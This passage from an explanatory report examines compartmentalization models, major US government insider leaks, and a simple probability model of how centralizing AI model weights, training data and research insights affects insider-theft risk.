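A firm might have three clients: Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst hasn't opened any client's files, so he can start with any of the three. If he opens a file on Oil Company A, he can still open one on Bank A, because banks and oil companies don't compete. But the system will refuse him files on Oil Company B. If he had started with Oil Company B, it would have refused him Oil Company A.

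Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula could not express this properly. If a manager wanted the analyst to take over a sick colleague's work on Oil Company B, someone would have to know whether the analyst had ever opened a file on Oil Company A, and Bell-LaPadula's labels do not record that.

The rule requires a minimum number of people. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, and even five might not be enough, because if all of them also choose to work on Oil Company A, none of them can work on Oil Company B.

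Information can also leak in two steps. The first analyst might copy Oil Company A's figures into a Bank A file, where a colleague who works on Bank A and Oil Company B would find them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let people write to a company's files only if they can't read undisguised information about any other company. An analyst who has opened files on both a bank and an oil company can write to neither. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) considered this very restrictive and proposed adding new walls as information moves between files.

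A Chinese wall could be useful wherever two secrets are much more valuable together than apart. With ordinary access lists, a person can be cleared for compartments one at a time, each for a good reason, until they know far more than anyone intended.

### What these controls leave open

Someone has to set the labels and maintain the access lists, and neither model protects against that person. The 1973 paper includes a proof that a system stays secure, as Bell and LaPadula defined it, when someone lowers a file's classification. The computer scientist John McLean illustrated the problem with an imaginary design called System Z. It obeys both Bell-LaPadula rules, but its administrator will temporarily lower the level of any file on request, so everyone can read everything without ever reading above their level. Researchers responded by adding a condition, called tranquility, that restricts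 when labels can change. Privileged users can also have technical ways around the rules, as Edward Snowden did while working as a systems administrator for the National Security Agency.

Integrators, who have to work across compartments, are hard to accommodate on systems that track labels automatically. A program that reads a Secret Crypto file and then a Secret Nuclear one marks everything it writes afterwards as Secret Crypto Nuclear. Anderson warns that without care, everything ends up in the highest compartment, or the system splits into thousands of tiny compartments that cannot communicate.

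Somebody must be allowed to break the rules to move information to a lower classification level. An analyst who edits a Top Secret report into a Secret one needs a program with permission to write to the lower level, and the Bell-LaPadula model has no way to check that she removed the right sentences. If she is dishonest, she can take secrets from every compartment she works in.

None of these controls apply to what people remember. In a passage that Rushby quotes, Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that they expected protection of "information containers rather than of the information itself". A remembered fact has no label, and a debriefing doesn't erase it. To keep people from disclosing what they remember, the government relies on the signed agreement and the threat of punishment, which work better on people who stay within reach of American courts.

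Pieces of information that are harmless alone can also reveal a secret when combined. An AI developer might let most of its staff know how many chips it has, and might announce in a company-wide message when a training run starts and finishes. Anyone who sees both can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days is about 43 million chip-hours, a good clue to the size of an unreleased model. The Obama administration allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy and that no single item reveals.

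But an official has to spot the dangerous combination first. Twenty facts make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and some of the missing pieces may already be public. Bell-LaPadula doesn't prevent someone from combining files, because a reader who is entitled to each one separately breaks no rule by opening them all. A Chinese wall could keep one person from opening both of two particular files if someone had foreseen the problem, but it couldn't stop two colleagues from comparing notes. Brewer and Nash left inference out of their paper and assumed that a firm could disguise a client's data well enough to share it.

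## What do the large government leaks show about central stores of secrets?

A need-to-know rule works only if someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that the US government had often been unable to do that. Agencies then began to share secrets more widely, and one of the largest leaks in American history came from a database they had built to share them.

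### From need-to-know to sharing

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report called resistance to sharing information the biggest obstacle to analysis that draws on every available source. In January 2000, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, held information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, one of the future hijackers. The NSA did not distribute it, and no other agency asked for it. According to the Commission, Hazmi and a second hijacker arrived in Los Angeles on 15 January and then lived openly in San Diego under their real names. In other cases, an agency shared information only within a compartment, or someone asked for information and could not get it.

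The commissioners thought the incentives made this worse. Officials could be dismissed or prosecuted for sharing too much, but they risked nothing by sharing too little because nobody ever confronted them with the consequences.

The commissioners proposed that report writers separate the facts from the sources and methods behind them, so that more people could read the facts. Anyone who needed more detail could request it, and the network would grant or refuse access and record who had asked. These controls would apply to each piece of data, so access to the network would not by itself let someone read everything on it.

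Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for FBI, report finds* (2002) describes how the FBI loosened access to its main system of case files, from which Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for Moscow, had taken much of his material. About eight months after his arrest, senior officials were often lifting the system's access restrictions because they seemed to be slowing the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The officials hardly involved the bureau's security staff in the decision. One result, probably unintended, was that investigators across the FBI could read material from intelligence surveillance warrants, although the law tightly restricts its use in criminal cases.

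### Manning and the diplomatic cables

The Defense Department built SIPRNet in the mid-1990s as a classified version of the internet, with web pages and search engines. By 2011 it connected about 2,000 department locations, where 400,000 to 500,000 people used it, all with at least a Secret clearance, according to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011). Takai was the department's chief information officer, and Ferguson was a senior intelligence official.

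The State Department added its cables, the confidential reports that pass between embassies and Washington. The project began in 2003 as Horizontal Fusion and became the Net-Centric Diplomacy database in 2006, Courthouse News reported from Chelsea Manning's trial. The Defense Department had requested and paid for the database.

Once the cables were on SIPRNet, the State Department did almost nothing to check who opened them. HuffPost reported that a State Department witness at the trial agreed that the department had relied on the military to prevent abuse. HuffPost also gave a reported figure of 2.5 million people with access. That is at least five times the Pentagon's count of its own users, so it may include people in other agencies.

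Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's under secretary for management, defended the arrangement at a hearing in March 2011. He said his department shared its reporting with 65 agencies and could not sensibly decide which private or lieutenant in each should read which cable, so it left that decision to the receiving agency. This is a reasonable division of labour if the receiving agency does its part, but much of the data on SIPRNet had little or no access control. Neither department was really controlling access to the single database where the cables were stored.

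Manning, a US Army private named as Bradley Manning in records of the time, was an intelligence analyst in Iraq. She took some 260,000 cables and 90,000 intelligence reports, according to figures in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the record of a hearing by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Many of the cables concerned countries unrelated to her work. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released material on the war in Afghanistan in July 2010, 400,000 logs from Iraq in October and the first cables in November.

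Senator Susan Collins complained that her credit card company could spot an odd purchase almost at once, while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads in under two months. That is more than 4,000 a day. An alarm set to catch downloads at that rate would probably have missed Linwei Ding's slow uploads at Google.

The military had started installing monitoring software in 2008. By the time of the leak, it was running on about 40 percent of systems in the continental United States but was not available in the war zone. Units there had pieced together many different systems that were hard to monitor uniformly. They also let people copy files to removable discs, because they needed to move data quickly between American and allied networks. "We took a risk," Ferguson told the senators, adding that most of the attention had been on outside intruders. Army investigators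 also faulted Manning's supervisors for running a lax secure facility, CBS News reported.

After the leak, the Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on all but about 12 percent of its SIPRNet machines. It put the exceptions under strict controls, such as designated terminals with a two-person rule. It also planned to give 500,000 users smart cards by the end of 2012, so systems could identify each reader and eventually grant access by role.

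The State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet in November 2010 but kept it on a more restricted network, JWICS, and continued to send cables directly to other agencies. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (2011) describes a possible replacement in which a search would return a cable's subject line but not its text. A reader who needed the full cable would have to request it through their own agency. This is close to what the 9/11 Commission had recommended seven years earlier.

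These repairs made the system less useful. Susan Swart, a former State Department official who had been responsible for moving the cables, testified that tightening access undid the system's intended benefits, according to Reuters' *Manning undid part of secret US intelligence sharing testimony* (2013). Collins and the committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, had feared this kind of overreaction. Collins pointed to the man who tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. A US embassy had received credible information about him, but the National Counterterrorism Center did not get it in time to put him on the no-fly list.

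Takai and Ferguson acknowledged that access by role has a limit too. It can keep a financial analyst out of intelligence files, but a general intelligence analyst needs "enormous amounts of data" to do the job. They also expected that it would be difficult to define the roles and to decide what each one may see.

### Snowden and the administrators

Edward Snowden worked as a contract systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. Between August 2012 and May 2013, he removed about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Snowden disputes the number. In posts that Common Dreams (2016) reproduced, he said the figure seemed to come from HEARTBEAT, a data system he had built with the approval of two levels of management.

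The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that Snowden used his administrator's access to search his colleagues' personal drives and obtained their security credentials by misleading them. Committee staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. Snowden called the review distorted and said it confused his authorized work with his whistleblowing.

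The NSA did not know how many people had access like his. It had tracked privileged users in a manually updated spreadsheet, which it no longer had when auditors asked for it. Its list of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move files on removable media, had become corrupted in the months before the leak.

After Snowden's disclosures the NSA began 40 security measures under the name Secure the Net. By June 2015 it had told Congress that 34 of them were complete. At Congress's request, the inspector general's auditors then examined seven that dealt with privileged users and visited four sites. They published their findings in August 2016.

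| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A new administration model, with tiers of access | Done |
| A count of system administrators | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users not covered |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
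| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved; numbers rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not achieved; numbers rose |

The last two failures came partly from poor counting. The NSA revoked some users' privileged access and made them reapply, then treated the result as a reduction without a reliable earlier count to compare it with. It did much the same with data transfer agents, and approvals kept rising over the following year. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the NSA wrote some internal reports on the measures only after declaring those measures complete.

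The two-person rule covered only entry to equipment rooms, where a second person can see someone open a cabinet or remove a drive. But an administrator can copy files over the network from a desk elsewhere, and the measures against that were two-stage authentication and monitoring. Two-stage authentication makes stolen credentials harder to use, but it doesn't stop an administrator who logs in under their own name. So monitoring was probably the most relevant of the seven measures to preventing a repeat of Snowden's leak, and it was one of the three that the auditors judged ineffective.

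The NSA replied that it had acted urgently while its mission continued, and that no set of measures could eliminate the risk. The auditors agreed with both points and accepted that the agency had reduced some insider risks. They still thought it should have made a plan and worked out how to measure completion before declaring success.

### Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

A secret can be exposed to too many insiders even when only one small organization holds it. The CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote tools for breaking into computers and kept them on its own development network, DevLAN. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had some of the tools and called the collection Vault 7.

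The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016. The range is so wide because the network, DevLAN, had no user activity monitoring and no robust record of server activity. The published findings do not include the number of DevLAN users.

The investigators described a network with few internal barriers:

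- Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments.
- Users shared passwords that gave them administrator-level access.
- Nothing effectively controlled removable media.
- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

DevLAN had nonetheless passed its certification and met all the agency's requirements. The CIA had installed better safeguards on its main office network but let operational units run their own systems, which the units said they needed for speed. Its security reviews covered privileged users on the main network but left out developers with unusual access and privileged users on systems like DevLAN.

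The task force did not name the employee in its public findings. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the Justice Department introduced those findings as evidence against Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer. His first trial ended without a verdict on the main charges, and a second jury convicted him in 2022.

The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year later. The investigators wrote that if the thief had secretly given the files to a foreign government, the agency might still not have known, and that a theft of most other data on its operational systems could have gone unnoticed in the same way. This is good evidence that the publicly known cases do not include every theft.

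The Gold folder, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code, had better protection than the rest of DevLAN. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder. WikiLeaks had published older material even though the folder held newer versions that were easier to use.

This is the closest any of these cases comes to a test of internal barriers, because the same thief apparently took the open parts of a network and left the guarded part. But the Gold folder was also several terabytes, which made it harder to copy, so the protection may not be the only reason it was left. RAND argues that size helps protect model weights for the same reason.

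The task force recommended dividing "knowledge, tools, and people" with physical and technical barriers and enforcing strict need-to-know rules for the most dangerous tools. It also wanted one officer to have the power to make sure every system was secure throughout its life, because nobody had been accountable for DevLAN.

### Teixeira and the ignored warnings

Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He worked in IT support for the 102nd Intelligence Wing, not as an analyst. The Air Force (2023) lists his job as cyber transport systems apprentice. He took classified information from his workplace and posted it on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

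This leak was far smaller than the other three. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images of classified information, mostly about the war in Ukraine. A person can read and photograph that much without triggering a download alarm.

The Air Force's inspector general found four occasions when people in Teixeira's unit saw him looking at or discussing intelligence that someone in his role had no reason to access. His supervisors knew but did not tell security officials for months, according to Military Times' *15 Air National Guardsmen disciplined in Discord server leak* (2023). The investigators thought that if any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted his access to the systems or the building.

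Knowledge of Teixeira's behaviour was also uneven. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, some members of the unit and its leadership had information about as many as four incidents, and a smaller number knew more. The inspector general concluded that Teixeira acted alone but that a "lack of supervision" enabled him.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander. It also took the unit's intelligence group off its mission and gave the work to other organizations, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). Losing the mission was a harsh penalty for analysts whose own work had nothing to do with Teixeira. These measures may both encourage and discourage reporting. Supervisors now know that silence can end their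 careers, but a unit that expects to lose its mission over a leak has a reason to hope that a suspicion proves unfounded.

### Job, technical rights or supervision

| Case | Store | Who could reach it | Main control missing or ignored | Volume taken | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2010 | Cables and war reports on SIPRNet | 400,000–500,000 Defense Department users; a reported 2.5 million in all | Access limits on cables; monitoring in the war zone | About 260,000 cables and 90,000 intelligence reports | Copying disabled on most machines; smart cards; cables moved to a narrower network |
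| Snowden, 2013 | NSA networks | Privileged users, whom the NSA had not reliably counted | Limits on and monitoring of administrators | About 1.5 million documents (disputed) | 40 measures, some incomplete in 2016 |
| Schulte, theft in 2016 | CIA development network | Users of DevLAN; no published number | Compartments, separate passwords, media controls, monitoring | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | Task force called for segmentation and strict need-to-know |
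| Teixeira, 2023 | Classified intelligence at an Air National Guard base | People with access to the unit's systems, including IT support | Supervisors' duty to report | More than 40 images | 15 people disciplined; group's mission reassigned |

Of these cases, Manning's is the one where the job best explains the access. She was in Iraq to provide intelligence support and needed a great deal of information about the war there, but she did not need most of the diplomatic cables. She could read them because the two departments had shared them with everyone on the network.

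Snowden got his access through technical rights broader than his job required. An administrator needs to keep a colleague's drive working but rarely needs to read the files on it, and ordinary permissions often don't separate the two. Schulte, a developer, needed some of the CIA's tools for his work. But users on the network shared administrator-level passwords, so almost anyone could have gained a privileged user's access, and it would have been hard to tell afterwards who had used it.

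Teixeira also had technical access, but the decisive failure was in supervision. His unit already had a rule against what he was doing, and people saw him break it more than once.

The other cases also had earlier warning signs, but much weaker ones. Manning had disciplinary problems before and during her deployment. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden was reprimanded after an argument about computer updates two weeks before his mass downloads began. The CIA's task force found that the agency had failed to act in a coordinated way on warning signs. But many employees quarrel with their managers and never leak anything. Teixeira's warnings were about the secrets themselves, so his supervisors could see that something was wrong without guessing at his character.

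### Would stricter compartments have stopped them?

Compartments by region would have kept most of the cables from Manning. She could still have taken the Iraq reports, or at least those relevant to her unit, and that alone would have been a serious leak. Disabling the disc drives would have reduced the loss of both cables and reports, without anyone having to decide which soldier should read which cable. It was also the fastest fix the Defense Department could make.

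New access lists would have done little to stop Snowden if he administered the systems that enforced them. Compartments restrain an administrator only when they are backed by something outside that person's control, such as encryption with keys that someone else holds, or a second person who must approve unusual actions. His colleagues' credentials are a further problem, because anyone who logs in as a member of a compartment gets whatever that member can see, however carefully the owner drew up the list.

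Compartments would probably have made the largest difference at the CIA, where most of the tools had none. A developer of one tool does not normally need the source code of all the others. Schulte could still have taken his own work, and the CIA would also have had to end password sharing, since the shared passwords would have opened any new compartment. Removing old data would have helped too, by leaving less history for a developer to steal.

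Stricter compartmentalization might have stopped Teixeira if a technical barrier had let support staff repair a system without opening its files. Written need-to-know rules already barred him from the intelligence he read, and his supervisors would have ignored stricter ones too. Investigators thought a single report to security could have led to limits on his access.

So stricter compartments would probably have reduced the leaks by Manning, Snowden and Schulte, though each may still have leaked something, and might have prevented Teixeira's. Either result would have required technical enforcement that covered administrators and support staff. This is a judgement about what might have happened, and hindsight makes it easier to see where the boundaries should have been.

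Hanssen's case shows how much harm a spy can do without evading any technical control. He spied intermittently from November 1979 until his arrest in February 2001, according to the Department of Justice Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed, according to a CBS News report on the same review.

With only his ordinary access rights, he could open every file he requested in the FBI's case-file system, including thousands in which he had no legitimate interest. Investigators found no sign that he had administrator access or had hacked into any files, according to Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). He stayed within the software's access limits but broke the need-to-know rule they were supposed to implement.

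Narrower permissions would have kept Hanssen out of many of those files. But he was a supervisor who spent much of his career in counterintelligence, catching foreign spies, and people in that work often need to know who is secretly helping their own side. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb, also passed on work he was entitled to see. A source's name is easy to remember, so neither a disc control nor a download alarm would stop a spy from passing it on. The inspector general's review therefore urged the FBI, as one of its 21 recommendations, to put more effort into detecting spies within the government.

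## How does keeping data and weights in one place change the risk from insiders?

Centralization affects both how likely a leak is and how much damage it does, and it can improve one while making the other worse. In the leak of the diplomatic cables, one analyst could copy about 260,000 of them from a single database. But scattering copies across hundreds of embassy computers would have left hundreds of machines to guard.

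### Fewer copies, larger losses

Every extra copy of a file has its own users, administrators and hardware. The second of RAND's weight security levels, WSL2, therefore requires weights to stay on servers and off laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this rule removes entire categories of attack on employees' devices. For example, a lost laptop can't expose the weights if they were never stored on it.

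WSL2 does much less to limit access. The whole development team can still reach the weights, and researchers may copy them to other servers as long as each copy has the same protection. RAND doesn't call for reducing the number of people with access until WSL3.

The drawback of a central store is that anyone who gets in can take everything. Its administrators can also access more than they could if the stores were separate. How much this matters depends on whether the company had several copies of one secret or several different secrets before it centralized them.

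Suppose a company has five data stores with ten administrators each, and every administrator has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given year. If all five stores hold the same weights, any of the 50 administrators can leak them, and the chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent. Moving to one store with ten administrators cuts that chance to 1 percent.

The gain disappears if the stores hold five different datasets, because each dataset has a 1 percent chance of leaking both before and after the move. Leaks become about a fifth as common, but each one exposes all five datasets instead of one. If the company keeps all 50 administrators and lets each of them run the whole store, every dataset's risk rises to 4.9 percent.

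### A simple model

The same arithmetic works for anyone with access. If each person has a chance p of leaking in a year, the chance that a particular person doesn't leak is 1 − p. If n people act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. So:

- chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person with access has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 percent with 1,000 people and 4.9 percent with 50. Over ten years, the chance with 50 people rises to 39 percent.

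Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on weights, made a similar calculation in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo doubted that the head of any leading AI company has 50 employees they could trust with 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even if they did, giving all 50 full access would leave nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. That is almost the same as for 1,000 people who each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, because the risk depends mainly on the expected number of leakers, n times p, which is one in both cases.

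If the 1,000 people work in five compartments of 200, each holding a fifth of the secrets, the chance that a given compartment leaks is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18 percent. The chance of at least one leak is still 63 percent, because all 1,000 people can leak something. But the expected share of the secrets lost in a year falls from 63 percent to 18 percent.

Exactly one compartment would leak in about 41 years out of 100, two in about 18, and three or more in fewer than five. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 18 percent raised to the fifth power, or about 0.02 percent.

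### The integrator problem

Those figures exclude anyone who works across compartments. If 20 integrators can each reach all five compartments, the chance of losing everything rises from 0.02 percent to about 2 percent. Even a single integrator with a 0.1 percent chance of leaking is five times as likely to cause a total loss as separate leaks from all five compartments.

Adding compartments does not solve this. A company that moves from five compartments to ten might need 40 integrators to put the work back together, which would double its chance of total loss to about 4 percent.

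Some integrators are easy to identify, such as a research director who decides which techniques go into the next model. Others are easier to miss. An administrator who can change the access lists has as much reach as an integrator, even if their own name isn't on any of them. Software can also have this reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show compartmentalized information to someone who isn't authorized to see it.

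Their strictest level, ISL5, bars staff in the most sensitive compartments from belonging to more than one at a time. A transfer requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several domains. Some people would still know about more than one compartment, because somebody has to decide how the pieces fit together and researchers who transfer remember what they learned before.

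### Adding a second approver

Suppose instead that taking anything out requires a second person's approval, and that the approver wrongly consents 10 percent of the time. Each person's chance of leaking successfully falls from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. The chance of a leak from the open store with 1,000 people falls from 63 percent to 9.5 percent.

| Arrangement | At least one leak in a year | Expected share lost | Everything lost |
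|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, open store | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 50 people, open store | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Five compartments of 200 | 63% | 18% | 0.02% |
| Five compartments plus 20 integrators | 64% | 20% | 2% |
| 1,000 people, open store, second approver | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Five compartments, 20 integrators, second approver | 9.7% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Requiring approval only for the 20 integrators would reduce the chance of total loss almost as much as requiring it for everyone. It would also interrupt far fewer people, so it is probably the best place to start.

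The 10 percent figure holds only if an insider has one approver to ask and that approver rarely consents. A busy approver who consents half the time would leave the open store with a 39 percent chance of a leak. An insider who can ask ten different approvers, each with a 10 percent chance of consenting, will find a willing one 65 percent of the time, which raises the store's risk to 48 percent. A company can prevent this by treating a refused request as a warning and telling the other approvers.

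### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that people leak independently, that they are all equally tempted, and that the secrets divide into equal parts, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

Relatives and friends sometimes recruit people into espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a Defense Department study, examined 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Among those who started in or after 1990, 60 percent volunteered and 40 percent were recruited. A relative or friend recruited four in ten of those recruits, or about one in six of all the offenders who started in that period. John Walker, a Navy radioman who spied for about 20 years, ran a spy ring.

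A shared cause can have the same effect without any recruiting. Mass layoffs or an unpopular military contract could anger people in every compartment at once, and shared passwords like those at the CIA could let one thief into every compartment.

As an extreme case, suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth year a crisis gives each person a 1 percent chance of leaking. Each person's average chance of leaking is still 0.1 percent a year. The chance of at least one leak in any given year falls from 63 percent to 10 percent, because the leaks are bunched together. But the chance of losing all five compartments, even with no integrators, rises from 0.02 percent to 4.9 percent, which makes the estimate for total loss the least reliable number in the model.

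Recruiters will probably pursue the people with the most access. RAND notes that recruiters can hide who they work for and invent a story that suits the target's beliefs. For example, a recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a supposed plan to slow it down. If such attention tripled the integrators' chance of leaking, the chance of total loss would rise from 2 percent to about 6 percent. But a company can check 20 people much more carefully than 1,000.

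Unequal temptation matters less for the overall chance of a leak. If ten of the 1,000 people each had a 10 percent chance of leaking and everyone else had none, the overall chance would be 65 percent instead of 63. Where those ten people work matters more. If they were all in one compartment, the other four compartments would be safe. If even one of them were an integrator, the chance of losing everything would be at least 10 percent.

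The value of a secret also isn't spread evenly across its parts. A fifth of a training recipe may be useless without the rest, so compartments would work better than the model predicts. Or one trick may account for most of the recipe's value, so the loss would depend on which compartment leaks. A thief also doesn't always need a whole file. Nevo pointed out that AI models still work reasonably well when compressed from 16 bits per weight to four, a quarter of the original information.

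### How often do insiders leak?

Published US government figures allow a rough estimate of how often people with access to the government's secrets become known spies or leakers. Herbig counted 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015, or about 2.6 a year. According to ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2,865,402 people had access to classified information on 1 October 2015. That is roughly 0.9 new cases per million people a year, about 1,100 times lower than the illustrative 0.1 percent.

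The size of the cleared population is unlikely to be the main source of error, at least for recent years. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) gives 2,949,756 people with access, only 3 percent more than four years earlier.

The count of cases is much less reliable. Herbig used published sources and accepted that there were surely more cases the government had kept quiet or never discovered. Some people who began spying shortly before 2015 had probably not been caught when the study ended, as Robert Hanssen went uncaught for more than 20 years. However, some of the 67 had no security clearance, so including them inflates the rate for people who did.

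The estimate fits AI staff especially badly. It largely leaves out employees who copy files before joining a competitor, and it leaves out people who leak by accident. Government staff with clearances have also passed background checks that most companies can't match.

The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that a foreign-born person in the United States had about a 1 in 2.2 million chance per year of committing an espionage-related crime and being discovered. This figure is even less useful here because most foreign-born residents have no access to valuable secrets. Companies were the victims in only 16.3 percent of the cases, so most of this evidence is about governments too. A survey of insider incidents at companies would help only if it separated theft from mistakes and reported how many people had access.

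| Assumed chance per person | At least one leak among 50 people | Among 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in a million (known US cases, per year) | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% (illustrative, per year) | 4.9% | 63% |
| 2% (Nevo's example, no period given) | 64% | Nearly 100% |

The highest and lowest assumptions differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so 63 percent is not a forecast for a real company. Comparisons between arrangements are more reliable. When leaks are rare, cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 reduces the risk about twentyfold, whatever the exact rate. Integrators also matter more at low rates, because five separate leaks in one year become extremely unlikely, while a single integrator can still cause a total loss.

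Dividing the staff achieves little when the leak rate is very high. If each person had a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, there would be a 92 percent chance that all five compartments leaked in any given year, even without integrators. The company would first need to hire more trustworthy people or put stronger controls on what they could take.

### Applying the model to each asset

Centralizing storage is usually right for weights, because every extra copy contains the same secret. Reducing access is the difficult part. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people could reach the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. In the model, the chance of a leak in a year is 26 percent when 300 people have access and 3 percent when 30 do.

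The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether to sharply cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure without such a cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought it unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. According to Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo acknowledged that hundreds of people do, in a sense, need the weights for their work, including those who build models and those who study their internal workings.

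Most people who work with the model need to use the weights but don't need to copy them. If technical controls separate the two, the risk of theft depends on how many people can take the file away, which could be far fewer than the number who work with the model. Compartments suit weights poorly because the file is most useful in one piece.

Training data is easier to divide than weights. If a company keeps its users' records in ten regional stores, a leak from one store harms roughly a tenth of the users, so the expected share lost is a sensible measure of the damage. Human ratings and engineered tasks can also be split by project. The exception is the mixing recipe, because whoever writes it needs to know what is in many datasets and how well each one works. These integrators may need only a summary of each dataset, not the data itself.

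Outside contractors can make the number of people with access much larger than a company realizes. When Scale AI left clients' instructions in documents that anyone with the link could open, that number had no real limit, and choosing employees more carefully would not have made up for it.

n is hardest to count for algorithmic insights because it includes people who have left. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and replaces 200 of them every year. After five years, 1,000 people have access to the weights, but up to 2,000 know at least some of the insights. The older insights may be out of date by then, which limits the damage.

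The model's architecture has a similar problem, even though it and the weights describe the same model. RAND notes that an engineer can carry the architecture away in their head, and that many more people need to know it. Central storage does little to protect this kind of knowledge, so protection depends more on compartments, which run into the integrator problem sooner.

### Would one merged AI project be safer?

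Some proposals would centralize much further by merging several AI developers into one national or international project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, examines whether this would make theft harder. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a very wide range of mental work.

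Merging would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. One project would have more money for security than any of the separate companies and would probably get closer help from the government. That help could be important, because RAND expects that no company can reach the highest of RAND's security levels for weights without the national security community. Supporters can also argue that a thief who wants any leading model will attack the developer with the weakest security, so strong security at the other companies does little to prevent the theft.

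The first argument against merging is that a single national project would be a more valuable target, so it would attract more determined attacks. These might also come sooner, before its defences were ready. This is a serious problem because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the isolated facilities required at ISL5 could take years to build and approve. A merged project could also employ more people in more buildings than the separate companies would have. The government could raise standards without a merger by providing or requiring strong security at several companies, and better technology might make that security cheaper for all of them.

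Suppose three developers have 1,000 insiders each, and every insider has the illustrative 0.1 percent chance of leaking. If the three have built similar models, a thief needs only one, and any of 3,000 people might supply it. Under the probability model, the chance of at least one leak is 95 percent. A merged project that gave access to only 1,000 of them would reduce that to 63 percent. The advantage would vanish if the larger prize tripled each person's chance of leaking, or if the project let all 3,000 keep their access.

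If the three developers have different secrets, merging looks worse. While they are separate, the chance that all three lose their secrets in the same year is 25 percent. In a merged project with 1,000 people who can see everything, the chance of losing all the secrets in a year is 63 percent. The project could keep the old companies as compartments, but it would lose much of the benefit of pooling research unless it added integrators, a role that did not exist when the companies were rivals.

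The security case for merging is fairly good for weights, provided the new project cuts access, but weak for insights, because a merger is largely meant to share them more widely.

Forethought concludes that merging AI projects into one would make the weights harder to steal but give attackers more reason to try, and that it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Merging might do more to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attempt a difficult theft and would have an even stronger motive. Forethought tentatively opposes merging, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one project.

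Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) notes various proposals for an international project, which would face a further difficulty. At ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign governments or foreign staff. A project run by several countries could not follow that rule and also treat its members equally. It would have to reserve its most important insights for one country's staff or rely on each member to vet its own people, some of whom might feel obliged to give their government a copy.

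## How can model weights be kept from the people who work with them?

Compartmentalization works poorly for weights, so the aim is to let people use a model without being able to copy it. RAND considered this feasible because most uses of weights don't require unrestricted read access to the full file.

### Fewer copies, fewer people

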